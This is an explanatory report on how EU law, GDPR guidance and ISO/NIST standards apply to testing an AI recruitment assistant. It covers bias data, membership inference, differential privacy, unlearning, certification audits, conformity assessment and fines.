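
A vendor needs to know who has a disability to measure whether the assistant wrongly rejects people with disabilities more often than others. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data and other "special categories", such as data on ethnic origin and religion. The original Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed this data to detect and correct bias.

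The 2026 amendment deleted that paragraph and moved the exception to a new Article 4a. Under the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the exception now also covers deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The employer can therefore use it to check the assistant for bias. Anyone who relies on it must:

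- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- apply current security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes
- control and document access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first

The use must also be "strictly necessary". The National Law Review reported that EU data protection authorities had asked lawmakers in January 2026 to keep that standard.

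Some of these safeguards make a bias test hard to repeat. If the vendor deletes the disability data after correcting the bias and replaces the language model six months later, it has to collect the data again to test the new model. The ban on access by other parties probably also prevents an outside laboratory from running the test on the same people. The vendor can keep its method and its counts, but a reviewer would have to trust that the counts are right.

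### The GDPR duties

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer on the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. These roles do not match the AI Act's provider and deployer. The employer is normally the controller of its applicants' files, with the vendor as its processor. If the vendor uses the same files to train a model for all its customers, it becomes a controller too. The GDPR has applied since 2018, so all these duties already apply, rather than starting in December 2027.

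Four of them matter most here. The tests in the table are possible examples, since the GDPR does not prescribe any.

| Duty | What it requires | A test for the recruitment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Protection by design and by default (Article 25) | Built-in safeguards, and by default only the data needed for each purpose | Search the training data for photographs, birth dates and health details |
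| Security (Article 32) | Protection appropriate to the risk, with regular testing of the measures | Plant a unique phrase in each of 200 invented applicants' files and look for it in emails to other people |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | An assessment of necessity and risk before any processing likely to create a high risk | Check that the assessment predates the training and covers leaks from the model |
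| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion on request, with exceptions, for example for legal claims | Delete an invented applicant, then search the database, the backups and the model's output |

The duty of security comes closest to a testing requirement, but it sets no acceptable leak rate. If the vendor checks 3,000 emails and finds none of the planted phrases, the rule of three supports the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 emails leak data. An assistant that sends 300 emails a day could stay within that limit and still leak someone's data twice a week.

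Article 27 of the AI Act also requires a public hospital that uses the assistant to assess how the assistant affects fundamental rights. Since the 2026 amendment, the hospital may refer to its GDPR impact assessment or copy the relevant parts, which saves work but adds no new test.

### When a trained model is anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If the vendor's trained model is anonymous, it legally contains no personal data, so an applicant has no right to have their data erased from it. In 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that they do not.

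A model does not store CVs as files. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and those numbers can retain enough about a person for somebody to recover it. For the EDPB, a model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely:

- somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
- somebody obtains such data by querying the model, intentionally or not

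The likelihood of each must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The model is therefore not anonymous if the assistant has memorised one unusual CV out of 100,000, even if the average likelihood is low. Some models fail by design, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

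The controller has to provide the evidence. Authorities may look at how it chose and filtered the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model against known attacks. They may expect more of a public model than of one that only employees can use. The EDPB warns that a successful test proves resistance only to the attacks it covered. If an authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the vendor's measures worked, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule, even if nobody has extracted a CV.

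The EDPB considers that if a vendor trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the original breach should not affect the model's later use. If the model still contains personal data, an employer who uses it should have checked that the vendor developed it lawfully. A vendor with doubtful training data therefore has a strong incentive to claim anonymity, which makes it more serious that the opinion neither defines "insignificant" nor gives a figure for it.

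### Newer guidance and a possible change to the GDPR

On 7 July 2026, the board adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation for public consultation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set three criteria, and data that meets all of them is anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of details is unique to one person, such as the only Finnish-speaking midwife in the dataset.
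- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to another source about the same person, such as a public career profile.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about one person.

Further analysis may still show that data failing a criterion is anonymous. The last criterion matters most for AI models, which usually contain no separate records to isolate or link. To apply it, the EDPB suggests comparing data made with a person's records to data made without them. Suppose the assistant suggests that a nurse left her last job because of illness. If a model trained without her file gives the same answer, the answer comes from general patterns. If only the model trained on her file gives it, that model reveals something about her.

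For an attack to violate the criterion, the attacker must also be able to tell which guesses to trust. In one of the EDPB's examples, a method infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation but gets only one right, and it does not violate the criterion because nobody can tell which one. A method that identifies one person with high confidence does violate it, even if it fails for everyone else.

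Under the draft, a vendor should not assume that nobody would be motivated to extract CVs, and a contract that forbids customers from trying does not count as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, so it recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

Lawmakers are meanwhile negotiating changes to the GDPR itself. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI without consent, on the basis of a "legitimate interest", according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text. Many companies already rely on this basis, but its use for training is disputed. The member states would keep the current definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating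 stance on Digital Omnibus*. The campaign group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026).

None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects Parliament to settle its position only in February 2027. The change would make it easier to justify training on applicants' CVs, but the vendor would still need the same tests because the change would not make the resulting model anonymous.

### Membership inference

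In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. If the vendor trained the assistant on applications to one hospital, a nurse's current employer could discover that she had applied there.

The simplest version uses the fact that a model tends to predict text it has trained on better than new text. The vendor could test for this as follows:

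1. It takes 101,000 past CVs, sets 1,000 aside at random and trains the model on the rest.
2. It selects 1,000 of the CVs used in training and measures how well the model predicts the words in each of them and in each of the 1,000 it set aside.
3. It chooses a cut-off that only 10 of the CVs set aside exceed. The attack would wrongly label these as training data, so the false positive rate is 1%.
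4. It counts how many of the 1,000 training CVs exceed the same cut-off. This share is the true positive rate.

If 10 training CVs exceed the cut-off, the attack is no better than chance. If 150 do, the true positive rate is 15%, and the model is revealing who was in the training data. How much an attacker learns also depends on which people they test. If half of those people were in the training data, about 94% of the positive results are correct, compared with 44% if only one in 20 was.

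Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of an attack's success. Suppose an attack is tested on 2,000 CVs, 1,000 of which were used in training. It identifies 100 of the training CVs with certainty and guesses on the other 1,900. It is right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance, but it has exposed 100 people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, which the EDPB cites, argues for reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. This fits the EDPB's view that an attack matters if it identifies even one person with confidence.

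Random selection is essential because, if the training CVs were from 2024 and the others from 2026, the attack might only be detecting newer job titles. An applicant can rarely use such an attack to prove that a vendor trained on their CV, since they would need to know how the model would have behaved without it, and only the vendor can arrange that comparison.

A low result does not rule out memorisation of a few details. To test for that, the vendor can add 100 invented CVs to the training data, each with a random six-digit staff number. After training, the vendor gives the model the rest of each CV and asks for the number. A guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so even one correct answer is strong evidence that the model memorised that number. Some of the invented CVs should appear several times, because models memorise repeated text more easily and real applicants often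 send the same CV to many employers.

### Differential privacy

Tests like these cover only known attacks. Differential privacy limits all attacks on the trained model, including future ones, by restricting how much any one record can affect the result. In a common method, the software calculates how each CV would change the model at each training step, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total.

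Let M be the training method, D the dataset with a particular CV and D′ the same dataset without it. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can become because of one CV, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. Now let S be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "this CV was in the training data". With the CV in the dataset, the probability of that answer is the true positive rate. Without it, the probability is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

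true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

At an epsilon of 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so if delta is negligible, an attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can reach a true positive rate of at most about 2.7%. The table also shows how sure an attacker who starts with a 50% suspicion could become.

| Epsilon | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
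|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 95% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

At an epsilon of 8, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which has no effect because no rate can exceed 100%. Applying the definition in the other direction lowers the limit only to 99.97%. The guarantee still restricts a more cautious attacker, whose true positive rate can be at most about 3% at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. Real attacks also often perform far below the limit, so a model with an epsilon of 8 may resist every known attack, but this is no longer mathematically guaranteed.

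Delta needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Picking one of 100,000 applicants at random and publishing their entire CV would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with an epsilon of zero and a delta of 1 in 100,000.

Membership inference can expose a false claim of differential privacy. A true positive rate of 15% at a false positive rate of 1% implies an epsilon of at least ln 15, or about 2.7. Allowing for chance in a test of this size lowers that minimum to about 1.9. A vendor that claimed an epsilon of 1 must have made a mistake in its software or its calculations.

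The protection also depends on what the guarantee covers. If it applies to each CV with an epsilon of 1, an applicant who has sent five CVs has an epsilon of 5, and the limit on an attacker's detection rate at 1% false positives rises from 2.7% to 99.3%. The guarantee covers only the vendor's own training, so the underlying language model may have learned the same person's details from the web. It also doesn't prevent the assistant from copying a medical history from the applicant database into the wrong email.

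Stronger privacy usually makes a model less accurate, especially for small groups. If only 12 of the 100,000 CVs contain a certain foreign diploma, the noise that hides one CV may also hide what the model could learn from all 12. The assistant might then wrongly reject those nurses.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC ask for

The NIST AI RMF describes privacy as the norms and practices that help protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. To make a system "privacy-enhanced", it suggests using privacy-enhancing technologies and collecting less data. NIST's separate Privacy Framework, from 2020, helps an organisation find out what data it holds, what problems could arise for the people concerned and how to limit the use of the data. Like the AI RMF, it is voluntary, and an organisation chooses the outcomes it wants to achieve.

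NIST gives far more technical detail in SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), which explains how to check a claim of differential privacy and lists common hazards. A buyer should ask for epsilon, delta and the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee protects one record or everything about one person. The buyer should also ask who sees the raw data and how well the vendor secures it, because a small epsilon gives little protection if a thief can copy the CVs. NIST does not set a value of epsilon that counts as private.

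ISO/IEC 27701 is a management system standard for privacy. An auditor can certify that an organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its privacy risks and set up a process for requests such as erasure. The certificate does not show how much a particular model has memorised. ISO/IEC 27091, still a draft, addresses privacy in AI systems more directly, but it is guidance. The data controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation acquires, prepares and checks data for AI and records its origin, so they overlap more with Article 10 of the AI Act than with the test for membership inference.

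A vendor therefore has good ways to measure privacy but no official pass mark. The AI Act and the GDPR do not mention epsilon, and the EDPB's opinion mentions differential privacy without giving a value. A vendor that reports an epsilon of 8 and one that reports 1 can both say they use differential privacy. A harmonised standard or a regulator could at least require vendors to report epsilon, delta, the unit of privacy and membership inference test results. Customers could then compare two assistants before anyone agreed on a limit.

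### Erasing one applicant from a model

If a rejected applicant asks the vendor to erase her data, the vendor can delete her file from the database and let the backups expire. But if the vendor also trained the model on her CV, the model contains no equivalent file to delete, because her CV slightly changed a very large number of parameters that the other 99,999 CVs also changed.

Retraining the model without her CV removes its influence, but retraining for every request would be expensive. The vendor could collect requests and retrain every month. That might satisfy the GDPR, which requires erasure "without undue delay" and normally gives a controller a month to respond. But a vendor that only adapts another company's language model cannot retrain the original, so anything that model learned about her would remain.

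Splitting the data reduces the computation needed for retraining. The vendor could divide the CVs into 20 groups of 5,000, train a separate model on each and combine their rankings. It would then need to retrain only one of the 20 models to erase one person. But each model would learn from fewer examples, and the 12 CVs with the rare diploma would be scattered across the groups.

"Unlearning" methods try to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it no longer reproduces the unwanted data, but the results can be fragile. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of compressing such models by rounding their parameters, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to keep the model useful, models retained on average 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after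 it, probably because unlearning had changed the parameters very little. If unlearning moves a parameter from 0.62 to 0.58, for example, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.6. Larger changes would survive the rounding but might damage the model's other abilities.

In its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the EDPB acknowledges that a model cannot easily unlearn what it has learned, according to *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) on the law blog Privacy World. The post welcomes the admission but argues that the guidelines do not always adjust their requirements to match. Model unlearning still appears among the safeguards in the law firm Revera's summary, *EDPB Opens Public Consultation on Web Scraping Guidelines for Generative AI*.

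A fair test of unlearning would compare the adjusted model with one retrained from scratch without the same people's CVs. The vendor could do this once for, say, 500 CVs to check its method, then use the method for individual requests. It should run the membership inference test on both models, before and after compression. A very low score for the erased CVs can be a problem, because if the model predicts them much worse than other CVs it has never seen, an attacker can tell that somebody had them removed.

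Differential privacy reduces the problem of erasing someone from a trained model, because a model with a small epsilon is already close to one trained without any given applicant. The protection weakens as erasure requests accumulate. If epsilon is 1 for one CV, it is 100 for 100 CVs together. No EU authority has said that a particular epsilon would excuse a vendor from erasing someone's data.

For most recruitment assistants, the safer design is to keep applicants' CVs out of the training data. Developers can train the model on invented or properly anonymised examples, and the assistant can read a CV from the database when it needs to rank the applicant. Erasing an applicant's data then means deleting the file and every copy of it, including those in search indexes and backups. An inspector can test the erasure with an invented applicant.

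## Who checks the evidence, and what follows from failure

An inspector could repeat most of the tests described so far, from counting wrong rejections to searching for an erased applicant's data. But the AI Act does not require anyone outside the vendor to examine the recruitment assistant before the first sale. A vendor that wants to show customers an outside assessment can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI. The auditor examines how the company manages its AI systems and may never run the assistant.

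### The clauses of ISO/IEC 42001

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). They have the same structure as ISO's other management system standards, so a company already certified for information security will recognise them.

| Clause | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Determine its role, who has an interest in its AI, and the boundaries of the management system |
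| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibility for it |
| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess the impact on people, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources, competent staff and controlled documents |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
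| 10. Improvement | Correct failures to meet the requirements and remove their causes |

Clause 4 requires the vendor to determine what job applicants need, because its decisions affect them and they therefore count as "interested parties". The vendor also determines which of those needs the management system will address. If applicants want a person to read every CV, the vendor can record that wish and leave it out of the system.

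The vendor also sets the boundaries of the system, and "organization" in the standard then means only the part of the company inside those boundaries. A vendor that sells both a recruitment assistant and a payroll chatbot could get a certificate that covers only the payroll team. An employer should therefore read the scope on the certificate before relying on it.

Clause 6 requires the vendor to have criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but the vendor sets the levels itself, as it would under the draft European standard on risk management. The auditor can check that staff assessed the assistant against the criteria and that management acted on the result. The auditor has no stricter figure to insist on, but can ask how the criteria fit the vendor's AI policy, which must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements.

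### Controls the vendor can leave out

According to the consultancy Advisera's page *What is ISO 42001?*, Annex A lists 38 controls in nine sections. NIST's comparison of its framework with the final draft of the standard gives their titles, which include verification and validation of the system, data provenance, event logs, suppliers and communication of incidents.

In the same comparison, NIST matches its outcome on security and resilience to seven controls, on subjects such as development data, staff roles and design documents, but not to the control on verification and validation. A vendor could therefore have all seven in place without ever testing its system with a CV that contains hidden instructions.

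Annex C names robustness, safety, security and privacy, according to the contents list of Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023). But the annex is informative, meaning that it suggests objectives an organisation might choose.

The vendor records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability, with a reason for including or excluding each one. It may also add its own controls. If a vendor excludes the control on suppliers because it writes all its own software, but it rents its language model from another company, a competent auditor should reject that reason. The statement must also cover every risk the vendor has identified and the measures against it, so an auditor can look for risks that have no control. A risk the vendor never identified is much harder to find this way.

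### The impact assessment

The AI system impact assessment is the part of the standard that most directly concerns applicants. In this documented process, the organisation identifies, evaluates and addresses the effects of its AI on individuals, groups and societies. The assessment partly makes up for the standard's definition of risk, which, like the one in ISO/IEC 23894, does not centre on harm to people.

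ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on carrying out an impact assessment. The draft covered in NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* has clauses on who is responsible, who approves the result, how to record it and when to review it. Because the standard is only guidance, an auditor can fail a vendor for having no impact assessment but not for ignoring ISO/IEC 42005.

Suppose the assessment identifies a risk that the assistant will reject nurses with foreign diplomas, and the vendor plans to recheck 200 rejected CVs a month. At the next audit, the auditor asks for the results. If nobody did the checks, the vendor has not followed its own plan and must correct this. If staff did the checks, found that the assistant wrongly rejects 30% of these nurses and started fixing the problem, the vendor may well keep its certificate even though the assistant is still rejecting them.

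### Who audits, and what the certificate shows

ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) sets conditions for auditors. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Until the end of 2027, the leader of an audit team may count three information security audits in place of three AI audits, because few people have had time to gain experience with the new standard.

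A certification body may not both advise a client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management and certify it. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. These rules remove one conflict of interest, but the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

Before the audit, the vendor must say whether it will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without the material. If it cannot, the audit does not go ahead until the vendor grants access. An auditor can therefore follow the rules and approve the vendor without having seen the assistant's code or training data.

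The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability and state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". The vendor may tell customers that its management system is certified, but may not label the assistant as certified on that basis.

| What the auditor can confirm about the vendor | What remains unknown about the assistant |
|---|---|
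| It has a criterion for acceptable errors | Whether the criterion is strict enough |
| It has a process for testing its systems | How many qualified applicants the assistant wrongly rejects |
| It assessed the impact on applicants | Whether the assistant discriminates against people with disabilities |
| It records where its data comes from | How much the model has memorised |
| It corrects the faults it finds | Whether a new form of hidden text would work |

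The left column still has some value. A test report goes out of date when the vendor replaces the language model, but a company with a working process should notice that it has to test again. Certification bodies also return for surveillance audits and can suspend, withdraw or narrow a certificate. A careful employer would ask for the certificate, the statement of applicability and the latest test results for the assistant.

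### Why the EU wrote its own standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system that covers 13 subjects, including a strategy for complying with the Act, testing before, during and after development, data management, monitoring after the sale and the reporting of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with many of these. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023) found that international standards already partly covered the Act's requirements for trustworthy AI.

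The remaining gaps have more to do with the standards' purpose than with missing paragraphs. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that international standards aim to protect an organisation's objectives, while the Act aims to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. International standards also focus on organisations, whereas the Act requires standards that cover particular products, from the first idea to monitoring and updates after the sale.

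The brief also says that standards must contain requirements, because a document with only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. They should be clear enough for others to verify compliance, as a long list of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". A standard may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system, so the brief calls instead for criteria that show whether the provider's own choices are appropriate.

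The European committee, JTC 21, declined in 2024 to develop risk management and trustworthiness standards jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", ETUC reported. It then started its own standards on quality management and conformity assessment. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the objective of the management system.

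The result was EN 18286, which has carried a presumption of conformity since October 2026. In the October 2025 draft, CEN/CENELEC take "quality" to mean compliance with all the requirements of the Act that apply to providers. A company cannot substitute its own goal. The draft also separates risks to the management system, such as a shortage of testers, from risks that arise in making the product, such as the wrongful rejection of nurses. Other clauses cover the supply chain, changes to AI systems, monitoring after the sale and serious incidents.

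The draft quality management standard also has gaps. Its procedure for consulting people about fundamental rights is in an informative annex, so providers don't have to follow it. Adam Leon Smith notes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the draft deliberately avoids normative references to other standards. Instead, it has tables showing how the standards relate to each other, which leaves providers free to choose their methods. A provider could therefore meet the quality management standard without using the European standards on cybersecurity or robustness.

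Buyers may find the numbering confusing because ISO/IEC 42001 is now also a European standard, EN ISO/IEC 42001. CEN approved it without changes on 13 March 2026, which makes it a national standard across the member countries of CEN and CENELEC. Following it does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A vendor that already follows it can use an annex in the EN 18286 draft to see which parts of the two standards correspond.

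### How the vendor approves its own system

Recruitment is one of the Annex III uses for which the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the vendor of the recruitment assistant would proceed as follows:

1. It compiles the technical documentation, which covers the design, the data, the risk management, the tests and their results.
2. It checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
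3. It examines the documentation to decide whether the assistant meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
4. It checks that the actual design process and the plan for monitoring after the sale match the documentation.
5. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the assistant in an EU database.

The vendor must keep the documentation for ten years. It needs a new assessment if it substantially modifies the assistant, and changing the language model may count as a substantial modification.

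The CE marking on the recruitment assistant means that the vendor has declared its own product compliant. The vendor takes legal responsibility for this declaration, but no authority has necessarily read the evidence, so a customer could easily misread the marking as an official approval.

The Act sets no education or experience requirements for the employee who does this check. The auditor for a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore has to meet stricter published criteria than the person who does the legally required assessment. The Joint Research Centre wants the standard on conformity assessment to include competence criteria for assessors, including those who assess their own company's systems. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that this standard might go out for public enquiry by February 2026. It was still in development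 in July, according to Portail Qualité.

Some biometric systems need an outside check. For example, a company selling software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces may assess itself instead of using a notified body, an assessment organisation approved by a national authority, if it has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications for the Act's requirements. If those standards do not exist, or the company has followed only part of them, it must use the notified body. Standards therefore affect who checks the system as well as what they check. As of October 2026, the only standard cited for high-risk AI covered quality management, so the company could not yet have chosen self-assessment.

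Software that only checks whether an applicant matches their own passport photograph is not in this biometric category. AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, goes through the product's assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body.

The Act's preamble defends self-assessment as suitable for an initial phase, given the experience of existing certifiers and the different nature of the risks. There are practical reasons for this, since an assessor who knows lifts well may know little about hiring discrimination, and a shortage of qualified assessors could keep good systems off the market for months. But self-assessment is weakest where the Act leaves the most to judgment. A vendor's employee can reliably check whether the logs exist, but will find it much harder to tell management, a week before launch, that a 3% rate of wrong rejections is too high.

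### Inspections, withdrawal and fines

National market surveillance authorities check systems after they go on sale. They can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data. They can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. If an assistant breaks the rules, the authority can order the vendor to correct it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

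The authority first needs a reason to investigate. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain, and providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Employers must tell applicants that they are using a high-risk system, and a rejected applicant can often demand an explanation of the system's role in the decision. But one explanation rarely reveals a pattern. A nurse with a foreign diploma may learn that the assistant ranked her low without learning that it also ranks 30% of similar nurses low. Trade unions, equality bodies and the vendor's own monitoring are more likely to reveal such a pattern.

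For most breaches of the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

| Vendor's annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 million (a small company) | €0.6 million | €0.6 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |
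| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |

These are upper limits, and authorities must consider factors such as the seriousness of the breach, the number of people affected and whether the company was negligent when setting a fine. A separate limit of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover applies to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A vendor that ran a test ten times and gave the authority only the one clean result could face this fine even if the assistant met the requirements.

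A fine may deter a small vendor less than the authority's other powers. Suppose repairing a fault would cost the €20 million company €400,000, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering it. Even at the maximum, the expected fine is €60,000. If the authority could also take the assistant off the market for six months, costing the vendor €5 million in lost sales, the expected loss would rise to €560,000, more than the cost of the repair. If the chance of discovery were 1%, the expected loss would fall to €56,000, and a vendor that considered only the money would not repair the fault.

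The chapter on penalties has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament. The duties for Annex III systems begin only in December 2027, so an authority cannot yet fine the vendor for failing to meet them.

### How NIST's framework gains consequences

The NIST framework comes closest to requiring an outside check in its "measure" function, where one outcome is that regular assessments should involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system "and/or independent assessors". A company can therefore meet this outcome with its own staff. Under the "manage" function, the company also decides what follows from a bad result, because it determines whether development or deployment should proceed.

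Lawmakers can attach consequences to the NIST framework. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024, is an early example. As passed, it required companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring, to run a risk management programme. It named the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guides to whether a programme was reasonable. The state's attorney general could seek penalties, but a company had a defence if it found and corrected a violation through its own testing or review and otherwise complied with either document or a comparable framework.

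Colorado's lawmakers later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 to allow more time to debate its content. The 2024 text still shows how a state can use the framework, but it is not a reliable guide to an employer's current duties.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 and is narrower. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group is not enough to prove intent. A vendor whose assistant rejected foreign-trained nurses by accident would probably not break this rule. A company avoids liability for a violation it discovers through an internal review if it substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the main framework, or with another recognised framework. Penalties can reach $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure.

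These defences are valuable to companies, but they have two weaknesses. NIST does not certify anyone, so the attorney general and the courts must decide what it means to comply with a list of broad outcomes. Both laws also refer to the latest version of the NIST document, so NIST can change what a company must show in a state court by revising the text, although it still describes the framework as voluntary.

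Contracts can be more exact. An employer could require the vendor to show that the assistant works for nurses, keep the test records open to inspection and refund the fee if wrong rejections exceed 2%. These terms would give a broad NIST outcome a measurement, a threshold and a consequence. A government buyer could influence many vendors by putting the same terms in a tender. However, the buyer and the vendor negotiate the threshold, and an employer that mainly wants to fill posts quickly may not insist on a strict one. A vendor that falsely advertises that it follows the framework may also break consumer protection law on deceptive claims.

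### The White House deadlines for auditors

The US government is also promoting outside audits of some of the largest AI companies. According to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

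On this schedule, the companies hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can start by learning how a company works, but cannot yet judge it against the standards. The value of the audits will depend heavily on what the standards require. If they require a company to have a testing policy, the audit would resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The auditor would learn much more about the product if the standards required a model to pass a specified test.

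The commitments are voluntary, so a bad audit report carries no automatic legal penalty. They also cover only these six companies, so a small vendor that builds a recruitment assistant on one of their models would not have to hire an auditor.

### Who writes the standards

In Europe, the dispute is about who writes the tests. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that harmonised standards are a poor tool for protecting fundamental rights because they are meant to stay technical and outside political judgment. It also questions whether the standards bodies have the legitimacy to write them. A committee can use engineering knowledge to decide how to count wrong rejections, but that knowledge gives it no special authority to decide how many a person with a disability should have to accept, which is a question about equality.

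Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman about the process. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also argued that a few large companies dominate the work. Its legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. The court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024).

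The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. Until then, in the Commission's view, the ruling on disclosure does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The distinction is legally coherent, but it means the public can read the final text without being able to see who argued for each clause. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but by then the committee has made many of its choices.

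The rules also make it hard to test the claim about corporate dominance. Under the code of conduct, participants may not reveal who said what without consent, or the speaker's affiliation, unless the information is in the official minutes. The online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission holds no official statistics on affiliation, but it cites a March 2025 committee questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

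That result is evidence against the view that industry simply controls the process, but it is inconclusive. A category such as "independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is why the complaint asked for the clients' names. A headcount also shows little about influence. A company can pay several employees to attend every meeting and draft text, while a charity may have one person covering five subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, lists the time commitment, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices among the barriers to civil society participation.

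People from outside industry do take part in the standards work. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) wrote that many more organisations and experts in fundamental rights were taking part than in standards for other product safety laws. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives these three bodies and an environmental coalition a total of about €4.2 million a year for standards work on all subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes making more organisations eligible for such funding and giving more grants to individual experts from civil society.

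The case for industry expertise is also strong. Someone who has never built a language model may write a test that nobody can run, or one that a vendor can pass without making its system safer. According to ETUC, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. In its presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the committee adds that many of its experts are new to drafting standards and that including different views takes time. Wider participation could therefore delay the standards further, unless new participants have money, training and technical support.

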